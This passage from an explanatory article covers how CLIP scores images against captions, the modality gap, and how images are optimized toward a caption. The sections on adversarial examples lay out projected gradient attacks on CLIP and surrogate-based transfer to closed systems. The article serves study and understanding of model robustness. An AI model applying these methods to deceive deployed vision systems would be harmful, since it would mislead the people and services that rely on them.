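# CLIP image-text similarity as a target for changing what an image shows, and its limits as a measure of meaning

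## How CLIP scores a picture against a caption

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Each list is an embedding, a point in a space that the two networks share. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between an image's embedding and a caption's embedding, and it serves as a measure of how well the caption fits the image.

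Encoders of this type are still widely used more than five years on. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) lists image classification, finding pictures from text and image generation among the common uses of CLIP's embedding space. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, pass the user's prompt through CLIP's text encoder. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) adds that the image encoder serves as the visual part of larger vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture.

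The similarity score is also a differentiable function of the pixels, so for any source image and target caption, a computer can work out which small changes to the pixels would raise the score, apply them, and repeat until the score is high. A person looking at the result sometimes sees what the caption describes, but often sees the source image with faint noise on it. Both outcomes result from how OpenAI trained the encoders and what the score can mean.

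### Two encoders and a matching task

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They searched for texts containing one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Their image encoder is either a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, or a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a transformer that takes in at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). A linear map takes each encoder's output into the shared space, which has 512 dimensions in several of the models. The model then rescales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings equals their dot product. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right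 angles and −1 when they are opposite.

The team first trained a model to predict an image's caption word for word. It learned to recognize the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted the caption's words without their order. The team then settled on the easier task of deciding which text, as a whole, goes with which image, because this was four times more efficient than predicting unordered words. The encoders can succeed at this task without accounting for every word, as long as the right caption scores higher than the alternatives.

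The alternatives come from the batch, the set of pairs that the networks process together in one training step. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $N$ for the number of pairs. The training loss, which the optimizer tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

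The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$ among all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The loss falls when the cosine of a true pair rises or the cosines of the mismatched pairs fall.

The temperature, $\tau$, is learned during training along with the model's other parameters. Dividing by a small $\tau$ enlarges the differences between cosines before they are converted to probabilities. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and capped its inverse, the logit scale, at 100 because larger values made training unstable. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the final temperature as 1/100, so the logit scale reached its cap during training.

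### How a small lead becomes a confident choice

The same calculation lets CLIP do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories without labelled examples of the task. The user writes one caption per category, usually with the template "A photo of a {label}.", computes the cosine of the image with each caption, multiplies by 100 and converts the results into probabilities. The best CLIP model of 2021 correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs into 1,000 categories this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

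Take a photograph of a dog and three captions, with invented but realistic cosines:

| Caption | Cosine | Probability at τ = 0.07 | Probability at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.30 | 58% | 99.3% |
| a photo of a wolf | 0.25 | 28% | 0.67% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.20 | 14% | 0.005% |

At the final temperature, cosine similarities are multiplied by 100, so 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 become scores of 30, 25 and 20. Each 5-point difference multiplies the odds by $e^5$, about 148, so a lead of 0.05 in cosine gives the highest score a probability of about 99%.

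That high probability depends on which other captions are in the list. Cosines of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between cosines affect them. Removing the dog caption raises the wolf caption's probability from 0.67% to 99.3%, although the picture and its score with the wolf caption haven't changed.

The training loss also stays the same if a constant is added to every cosine in the batch, and a true pair does not need a cosine near 1. Suppose that all 32,767 wrong captions in a batch had the same cosine with an image. At a logit scale of 100, a lead of about 0.10 over them would give the right caption a 50% probability, and a lead of 0.15 would give it 99%. Consistent with this, the real image-caption pairs in *Modest-Align* (2025) cluster around a cosine of only 0.30. Training determines the order of captions within a batch and, roughly,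 the margins between them, but it does not set a cosine value that means "true".

Even the order in which CLIP ranks captions can depend on their wording. Chowers and colleagues show a photograph that CLIP labels a dog when the captions begin "a photo of a" and a frog when they begin "photograph of the". They found that changing the template can lower such models' accuracy by more than 6%. In 2021, Radford and colleagues worked around this by averaging the embeddings of 80 templates, which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 3.5 points over the single default template.

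SigLIP, a variant from Google DeepMind, replaces the competition among captions with a separate yes-or-no question about every pair. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, sum the following term over all pairs in the batch:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij} + b)}\right)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is +1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and $t$ and $b$ are a learned scale and offset. The offset supplies a kind of threshold, because the model gives a pair even odds of being true when $t\,s_{ij} + b = 0$. But training fits that threshold to batches in which wrong pairs vastly outnumber right ones. At test time, as *BiCLIP* (2026) describes, users typically compare SigLIP's scores across candidate captions.

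Both losses also assume that the caption of one image is false of every other image in the batch, an assumption Zhai and colleagues call noisy and imperfect. If a batch contains two photographs of beaches and one is captioned "a day at the beach", the loss treats that caption as wrong for the other. The encoders learn from which text accompanied each picture on the web, which is only a proxy for which texts are true of it.

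### Why matching pairs score so low

A cosine of 0.30 marks a good match between a picture and a caption, but two unrelated photographs tend to score higher. Liang and colleagues compared the embeddings of 5,000 images from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, at the final layer of CLIP's vision transformer. The average cosine over all pairs of images was 0.47.

The reason is what Liang and colleagues named the modality gap. Image embeddings occupy one narrow region of the shared space and text embeddings another. In CLIP, the centres of the two regions lie 0.82 apart, on a sphere of radius 1. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between the centres equals the average image-image cosine plus the average text-text cosine, minus twice the average image-text cosine. Since 0.82 squared is about 0.67, the cosine for pairs of the same kind is about 0.34 higher on average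 than for mixed pairs, whatever they show. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports average cosines of about 0.3 within each kind and about zero across them, also on MSCOCO. These averages differ from those of Liang and colleagues, but the difference between same-kind and mixed pairs is nearly the same.

Image-text and image-image scores are therefore not on the same scale, and 0.30 between a photograph and its caption can be better evidence of a match than 0.60 between two photographs. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute a further claim by some researchers that CLIP's image-image scores are miscalibrated because the loss never compares two images. On a simple set of cat and dog photographs, ranking the images by their similarity to a caption gave a mean average precision of 99.3 out of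 100, while ranking them by their similarity to another photograph gave 87.1. But DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, did worse on the second test, at 81.8. Herzog and Wang attribute the lower image-image results to the ambiguity of a photograph as a query. A photograph of a cat on a sofa can match one of a dog on a sofa because of the sofa, whereas the word "cat" specifies only the animal. They also found almost the same distributions of scores in SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2, although SigLIP2's training does compare images with images. The gap between the two kinds of score therefore seems to be normal for such encoders rather than a sign of a missing term in the loss.

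The cause of the gap is more disputed. Liang and colleagues argued that it starts at initialization and that the contrastive loss then preserves it. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and each random initialization gives a different cone, so the outputs of the two encoders are separated before training begins. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several rival explanations proposed since, including mismatched training pairs, too little training and an imbalance of information between pictures and captions. It adds that most of these works tested their hypotheses on a small number of pairs.

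Work from 2026 by Chowers and colleagues attributes more of the separation between image and text clusters to the loss. They prove, under certain assumptions, that if the two clusters start out tight and separate, the first training steps flatten each one along the line that joins them. Once the clusters are flat and the matching is close to one-to-one, attraction and repulsion along that line cancel, and all further progress happens in other directions. The loss approaches zero once every item's nearest neighbour in the other cluster is its true partner, so moving the clusters closer together would then reduce it very little.

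The gap can also form without the initial separation that account relies on. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two small transformers identical initial weights and trained both on handwritten digits, so there was no difference in modality. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP ends with, the two sets of embeddings coincided at the start but separated immediately afterwards. They attribute this to the denominator of the loss. With two independent encoders, the optimizer can reduce the similarity of wrong pairs by moving all images away from all texts. When the researchers added wrong pairs of the same kind (image with image, text with text) to the comparison, the gap shrank, and retrieval on MSCOCO stayed as good as before.

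The experiment shows that a gap can form without separate starting points, although it used 28-by-28-pixel digits, which are very different from CLIP's 400 million web images. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) likewise attributes the gap to the objective rather than to initialization. Both causes were present in CLIP, and it is still unclear how much the lack of detail in web captions adds to them.

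The size of the gap is a poor guide to how well a model classifies. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap shrank more or less steadily as either encoder grew, apart from a small uptick among the largest models, but zero-shot accuracy showed no such steady trend. The geometry that Chowers and colleagues describe would explain this. If the gap is perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from one another and texts from one another, it adds the same amount to every squared image-text distance and doesn't change the ranking. In their analysis, the gap does affect stability. Moving one cluster towards the other kept accuracy the same and made the model less likely to switch its answer when they disturbed the embeddings.

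### Terms for deliberate changes

Changing a picture's score means changing its pixels, and most of the terms for this come from adversarial machine learning. The gradient of the score lists how fast the score changes with each pixel value. CLIP's usual input, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, has 150,528 such values. For each one, the gradient gives whether a tiny increase or decrease would raise the score, and how steeply.

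An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model misclassify it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the attack targeted when the attacker chooses the wrong class and untargeted when any wrong class will do. Semantic manipulation is the broader idea of changing an image so that a person or a model identifies different content in it. A standard adversarial example does this only for the model, while a person still sees the original content.

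The perturbation budget (ε) is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, ε = 1/255 lets each value change by one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, which nobody would notice. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *FPT-Noise* that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, reduced CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets to 0.07% at that budget. This is less surprising given how small a change in the cosines can reverse a classification. In the dog photograph example, lowering the cosine for "dog" by 0.05 and raising the cosine for "wolf" by 0.05 changes the classifier's output from 99.3% dog to 99.3% wolf.

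Computing the gradient directly requires access to the model's weights. To target a closed system, an attacker can instead optimize the image on an open model, called a surrogate, and then give it to the closed system. If the altered image has the intended effect there too, the change is said to transfer. NIST cites several papers that explain transfer by the overlap between the decision boundaries that different models learn. CLIP is a convenient surrogate because OpenAI published its weights, so anyone can compute its gradients.

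## Changing pixels to raise the score, and why the result can look like noise

Anyone who has CLIP's weights can raise an image's score for a chosen caption. A program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, using the same calculus that adjusts the weights during training.

The program encodes the target caption once, because the caption never changes. It then encodes the image, computes the cosine between the two embeddings, and works backwards through the image encoder to get the gradient of that cosine with respect to every pixel value. It changes each value slightly in the direction that raises the score. If a value now differs from the source image by more than ε, the program moves it back to that limit, and it also brings any value darker than black or brighter than white back into range. It then repeats the cycle with the changed image.

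Write $x_0$ for the source image, $c$ for the target caption, and $f$ and $g$ for the image and text encoders. The score is $s(x) = \cos(f(x), g(c))$, and the program looks for

$$\max_x\; s(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; 0 \le x_i \le 1 \;\text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

One round of the procedure is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla s(x^{(k)})\right),$$

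where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, the operation that returns stray values to their limits. This is projected gradient ascent. The literature usually calls it projected gradient descent, because most people minimize $1 - s$, which comes to the same thing.

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) ran it on ImageBind, an encoder for images, text and sound whose image part starts from CLIP's weights. They gave each of 100 ImageNet photographs a randomly chosen target caption.

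| Largest change to any pixel value | Average similarity to the target caption | Share classified as the target |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.09 | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 8/255 | 0.92 | 100% |
| 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% |

Photographs paired with their correct captions scored 0.29 on average, so changing each value by one brightness step was enough to give a photograph of something else twice the score of a true match. The visible content stayed the same. After a change of 16/255, a separate image classifier still gave 77% of the pictures their original label, compared with 85% before the change, and gave none of them the target label.

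The procedure does not require knowing how the embedding will be used, which is why *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) calls such attacks task-agnostic. Results from Zhang and colleagues support this. When they passed the embeddings of the altered pictures to an image generator, 64% of the generated pictures showed the target class and none showed the original.

### How invisible changes add up

For a small change $\delta$, the score rises by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its slope. Under a per-pixel limit, the best choice is to move every value by the full ε in its favourable direction, which gives

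$$s(x+\delta) - s(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

If, for illustration, the average slope is 0.00005 and the budget is 8/255, each pixel value adds less than two millionths to the score on average. Over all of CLIP's 150,528 input values, the gains add up to 150,528 × 0.00005 × 8/255, or about 0.24. That is nearly five times the lead of 0.05 that gave the dog caption 99.3% in the earlier example.

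Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. With equal slopes everywhere, a random pattern of plus and minus 8/255 would typically shift the score by 0.0006, about 390 times less than a pattern chosen to raise it. This is why grain from a camera sensor can have little effect on a photograph's score even when the photograph is easy to attack.

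*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard architectures with random initial weights, the sum of the absolute slopes grows as the square root of the number of inputs. At that rate, doubling an image's width and height would double the gain available under the same limit on how much each pixel can change. The proof covers only untrained networks, but the paper reports that average gradient size closely tracks vulnerability in practice.

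Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that this near-linear adding-up is why adversarial examples exist. It can't be the whole explanation, because recomputing the gradient after each small step works better than taking one large step, and in a truly linear network recomputing would make no difference. The illustrative estimate also gives a gain of only 0.03 at 1/255, while the measured gain for ImageBind was 0.48. To produce that gain in an image of CLIP's usual size, the slope would have to average at least 0.0008 along the way, sixteen times the illustrative figure.

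### Why the changes look like noise

Nothing in the objective requires neighbouring pixels to change together. To draw a cat's ear, a program has to darken or brighten hundreds of adjacent pixels in a coordinated way. The update rule raises or lowers each pixel value separately, so the result is usually a fine grain with no visible shapes.

An embedding also has far fewer numbers than an image has pixel values, so a vast range of images can have nearly the same embedding. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, describe the images that match one embedding as a region containing both recognizable pictures and noise-like patterns. They got noise when they optimized the pixels directly, but the same encoders produced recognizable scenes when they optimized the picture at several resolutions at once.

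### The images that score above a threshold

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure how much of image space such a region takes up. They define the perceptual manifold for a caption as the set of all images whose CLIP similarity to that caption is at least 0.6. The threshold is deliberately strict. Photographs reach only about 0.3 for a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise reaches about 0.25, or 0.17 when the caption is long and detailed. For ordinary classifiers, they used a threshold of 90% on the class probability, or 80% for ImageNet.

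Each sample began as an image of pure random noise, which gradient ascent changed until the score passed the threshold. The only constraint was that pixel values stay between black and white; there was no budget ε.

They then estimated the dimension of the collection. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

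The ratio is 20 if the samples vary equally along 20 directions and not at all along the others, and it equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in every direction. A second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In high dimensions, this measure gives only a lower bound.

| Set of images | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
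|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |
| Photographs of those scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Small photographs of cats | 3,072 | 10 | 21 |
| Standard classifier, small images | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Standard ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |

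The small images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. In the matching CLIP test, the team optimized images of that size and enlarged them before encoding.

All the CLIP samples looked like noise to people. One caption was a string of random letters, for which no photographs exist. The set of images for this caption had the same dimension as the sets for real scenes, within statistical error, and its samples looked no different. So the caption's meaning has little to do with why these sets are so large. The text encoder assigns an embedding to any string, and gradient ascent can find images whose embeddings are close to it.

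Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. According to them, CLIP gives high scores for "bedroom" to exponentially many images in which no person would see a bedroom.

### From dimension to distance

The larger claim is that this mismatch explains why adversarial examples exist. If the set of images a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of a dog lies close to that set, and a tiny change is enough to make the network label it "cat".

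The authors make this precise with a toy model. They replace the set by an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions inside a space of $D$ pixel values, place it at random, and ask how far a random image is from it. The expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{distance}^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 comes from the fact that two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square. In each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, the image has to cover that whole difference. In the other $d$ directions the ellipsoid's own width covers some or all of it. For CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance drops from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. Two random images are 512 apart on the same scale.

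The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but a squared distance of 50 is far too large for an invisible change. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The formula also needs $R$ because dimension alone doesn't determine distance: a small ball has full dimension but can be far from most points.

The stronger evidence comes from real networks, 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers that the team took from RobustBench. This public leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly under attack, here with an attack budget of 8/255. The standard model had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. Its participation ratio was about 3,060, as shown in the table. The ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, down to about 250 for the most robust models, still about 25 times the value for photographs.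 As the ratio fell, the squared distance from random noise to the set rose from near zero to about 600. A smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same two trends.

Some samples from the most robust classifiers also began to resemble recognizable objects. In samples from a model with 71.07% robust accuracy, the team could recognize a horse, a dog and a deer, and the participation ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80. In a model with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016, and every sample still looked like noise. This pattern may mean that shrinking the set makes a model more robust, but most of these models got their robustness from training on adversarial examples, which could cause both changes independently.

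### What the starting noise contributes

The measured dimensions may be too high because every sample began as random noise. Noise varies equally in all directions, and an image that needs only a small change to pass the threshold is still mostly noise. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows a similar bias in measurements of language models, where noise spread evenly over all directions pulls the participation ratio towards the full number of dimensions.

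It is possible to estimate what the starting images alone would give. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a limited number of samples lowers the participation ratio in a predictable way. When every pixel value is available and only the images are a sample, their formula reduces to

$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of samples}} + \frac{1}{d_{\text{true}}}.$$

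A million images of pure noise would then measure about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at CLIP's usual size. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples and reported about 3,060 for the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, over 130,000 for the ImageNet one and over 135,000 for CLIP. The noise would have given roughly the same values before any optimization. The samples from standard CIFAR-10 classifiers also had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. Only the small-image CLIP test, at 2,650, was clearly below the value for noise.

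This somewhat weakens the test on 18 classifiers. If the optimizer barely has to change the starting noise, the distance is small and the participation ratio is automatically high. If it has to change the image a lot, little of the noise survives and the ratio can fall. The two predictions the team confirmed therefore partly test the same thing.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the collected samples spread out, not how many directions are free. Because the score is continuous, an image above the threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. The set of images above the threshold therefore has all 150,528 dimensions in the ordinary sense, as it would for any continuous score, including a perfect one.

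The comparison with photographs largely holds, even though photographs of bedrooms are only some of the images that a person would accept as showing a bedroom. People also recognize a bedroom under heavy grain, but if the grain contributed as much total variance as the photographs, the participation ratio would rise only from 20 to about 80, still far below 135,000.

Earlier work suggests that the large dimension doesn't depend on starting from noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from training photographs of a different class than the target. They took a random flat slice of image space through each photograph and searched only within that slice for an image that the classifier assigned to the target class. In three dimensions, two random lines almost always miss each other, but a line and a plane almost always meet.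 Similarly, if a slice with few dimensions is enough to hit the set of images assigned to the target class, that set must have many dimensions. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, so the set for every class has more than 3,000 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space. Drawing the starting images from other distributions made no difference.

That study supports the claim that these sets are high-dimensional in ordinary classifiers, though it did not test CLIP. Its models with higher-dimensional sets coped better with random noise and 15 kinds of image corruption, whereas in the 2026 work robustness to attack goes with lower dimension. The two results may both be right, because they concern different kinds of robustness and measure dimension differently. But Fort and colleagues also found lower dimensions in networks trained on randomly shuffled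 labels, which had learned nothing that carried over to new images, so a low dimension by itself does not show that a network's categories match those of people.

The relevant distance for actual attacks is the distance from photographs. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their ascent for the class "truck" in the CIFAR-10 classifiers, starting from natural images instead of noise. The distances closely tracked those from noise but were slightly shorter. They did not measure the dimension of the results from these runs.

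### A threshold that photographs do not reach

The CLIP threshold of 0.6 is also a problem because photographs score about 0.3. The perceptual manifold for "a photo of a bedroom" therefore contains practically no photographs of bedrooms, and the dimension counts being compared, over 135,000 and 20, describe two sets that hardly overlap.

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would include the photographs, but it would still include the noise images, since every image that scores above 0.6 also scores above 0.3. White noise, which scores 0.25, would need only a small change to reach the new threshold. The main finding holds despite this objection, because gradient ascent from random starting points still finds noise images with very high scores.

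The set can contain almost no images and still pass close to almost any image. A random image scores about 0.25 and lies outside the set, which is why the team had to optimize every sample.

Between 0.2 and 0.3, a higher CLIP similarity is some evidence of a better match, because both matched and mismatched image-caption pairs fall in that range. Hardly any photographs score 0.6. To reach that score, an optimizer has to push the image's embedding part of the way across the modality gap, into a region that the encoder's training on web pictures barely covered. A similarity of 0.6 is therefore better evidence that someone optimized the picture than that it shows what the caption describes.

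### Noise patterns as useful signals

Another explanation, for years the most influential, is that the noise carries real information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget. Training selects features only for usefulness, so a classifier learns faint, fragile patterns as readily as ears and tails.

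"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people. They trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

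A little of that accuracy may have come from visible content, because when target classes are random, the alterations can leave weak traces of the target in that content. To guard against this, the team ran a second version in which every image of a given class had the same wrong target class, so a classifier that learned from visible content would give wrong answers on the test. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

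The same reasoning seems to apply to CLIP, whose loss rewards any pixel pattern that helps pick the right caption out of a batch. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that such patterns are much less useful under other kinds of training. They extracted robust and non-robust features from supervised classifiers and trained new encoders on each set. With a contrastive method that matches two versions of the same image, the robust features gave 79% of the accuracy obtained with ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and the non-robust ones gave 43%. They conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This doesn't rule out shortcuts specific to CLIP, since the features came from supervised classifiers and the contrastive method used no captions.

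Some adversarial examples don't fit the account. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed examples with alterations from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this kind adversarial bugs, meaning that they exploit flaws specific to one set of weights.

Two papers trace the weakness to how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the directions for different features have to overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) splits the reading for a feature into its own activation and interference from other active features with overlapping directions. In natural images few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate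 combinations that never occur in natural images, so that the interference adds up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much interference in non-robust models as in robust ones. CLIP's features probably overlap too, since several of its models have only 512 dimensions to represent everything a caption might mention.

Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features can't be the only cause, because robust classifiers shrink the whole perceptual manifold rather than just ignoring particular features. That measurement depends heavily on the starting noise, which weakens the objection. Their caption of random letters is harder to explain with fragile features. Presumably no web picture came with that text, so no pixel pattern can have helped to predict it during training. Superposition may explain this case. The random letters still have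 an embedding, which overlaps with the directions of real features, and an optimizer could combine the patterns for those features until the score passes 0.6. This is a conjecture for CLIP, but it would explain why an optimizer can match a nonsense caption as easily as one describing a bedroom.

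## Restricting the search so that people see the target

Researchers use several methods to keep gradient ascent from ending in noise. Some let the program change only the input of an image generator, or only a few colour settings. Others leave millions of values free but change the objective or how the program assembles the picture. All of these methods still use CLIP's embeddings to determine what the picture should show.

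### Searching a generator's latent space

A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator, which turns a list of numbers called the latent code into a picture. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs, and the generator improves until the second network has difficulty doing so. After training, almost any ordinary code gives a plausible picture. StyleGAN2, from NVIDIA, is a GAN best known for faces, and there are versions for cars, churches and dogs. A program that changes the code instead of the pixels can add little adversarial grain, because a face generator mostly produces faces.

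Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, used this to edit photographs. They first look for a code $w_s$ from which the generator reproduces the source image, a step called inversion. Gradient descent then looks for a new code $w$ that minimizes

$$1 - \cos\big(f(G(w)), g(c)\big) \;+\; \lambda_{1}\,\lVert w - w_s\rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda_{2}\Big(1 - \cos\big(R(G(w)), R(G(w_s))\big)\Big)$$

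As before, $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's encoders and $c$ is the target caption. $G$ is the generator and $R$ is ArcFace, a face recognition network. The first term falls as the CLIP similarity rises, the distance term keeps the code close to where it started, and the identity term penalizes turning the face into another person's. All three networks stay fixed, and only the code changes. The code has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, while a 1,024 × 1,024 picture has about 3.1 million values.

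One edit took 98 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The prompts included hairstyles, expressions and the names of celebrities. For the names, the team lowered the weight of the identity term, since the edit was supposed to change the person. Because the results were somewhat sensitive to these weights, Patashnik and colleagues also trained a small network for each prompt that predicts the change in the code for any given face. For a given prompt, the changes predicted for different faces had an average cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.84. So "purple hair" changes the code in nearly the same way for every face, and the generator determines how the hair looks on each head.

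The generator also limits what the method can do. According to *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021), such a search can turn a wolf into a lion if the generator was trained on both, but it can't produce a cat with a generator trained on dogs or turn a photograph into a painting.

Inversion fails on details that were rare in the generator's training pictures. *DiffusionCLIP* (Kim, Kwon and Ye, 2021) shows a portrait with a hand on the cheek that standard inversion methods could not reproduce, and edited churches that look like different buildings. These changes occur because the generator replaces what it can't represent with something more common in its training pictures, not because the caption described them.

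A generator that covers a wider range of pictures avoids some of this but is harder to constrain. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) searched the latent codes of VQGAN, a network that represents a picture as a grid of vectors from a learned codebook. The search can start from random pixels to generate a picture or from a photograph to edit it. Without further restrictions, the pictures tended to be unstructured. Averaging the loss over many randomly cropped and distorted copies of the picture helped, but patches of unwanted texture remained. The team reduced these by adding a penalty on the average squared value of the code, which pushes the parts that contribute little towards zero.

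Crowson and colleagues also asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well generated pictures matched their prompts, and to put the match ahead of good looks. Over 12 prompts, VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. The open model minDALL-E averaged 2.7 and two versions of OpenAI's GLIDE averaged 2.3 and 3.3, even though the team showed the best of five attempts for each competitor and a single attempt for its own method. The test was small, since each prompt's average is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six ratings per picture. The team also chose the prompts, and it had to use reduced versions of the competing systems because OpenAI had not released the full ones. Even so, ratings this high mean that people saw roughly what the prompts described.

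As a second check, which did not use CLIP's score, the team generated six pictures in the style of well-known artists and ran each through Google's reverse image search. For all six, the most similar image was a real painting by the intended artist.

Both checks covered pictures made from scratch. For edits, the paper only shows examples. In one, the prompt changes the colour of a bus, whereas an older method, Open-Edit, tinted the entire scene.

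### Comparing directions instead of positions

A generator that makes images of dogs must itself be changed before it can make images of cats. Gal and colleagues did this without any pictures of cats, by training the generator's weights on feedback from CLIP. *HyperDomainNet* (2022) puts the number of weights involved at 24 million.

The plain CLIP loss, 1 minus the similarity to the target caption, failed here in every domain the team tried. The optimizer found weights that made the generator add pixel-level perturbations, and the outputs drifted towards a single image. StyleCLIP had used the same loss successfully with the generator's weights fixed, which kept the pictures realistic. Letting the weights change removed that constraint.

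The drift towards one image has a simple cause. The plain loss pulls every picture towards the same point in the embedding space, so a generator that produced one high-scoring picture for every code would do very well. Gal and colleagues replaced it with a directional loss, which compares the change in the image embedding with the difference between two texts:

$$\Delta T = g(c_{\text{target}}) - g(c_{\text{source}}), \qquad \Delta I = f(x_{\text{new}}) - f(x_{\text{source}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{dir}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}$$

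For a dog generator, the texts might be "Dog" and "Cat". For each code, a frozen copy of the original generator produces $x_{\text{source}}$, and the copy in training produces $x_{\text{new}}$.

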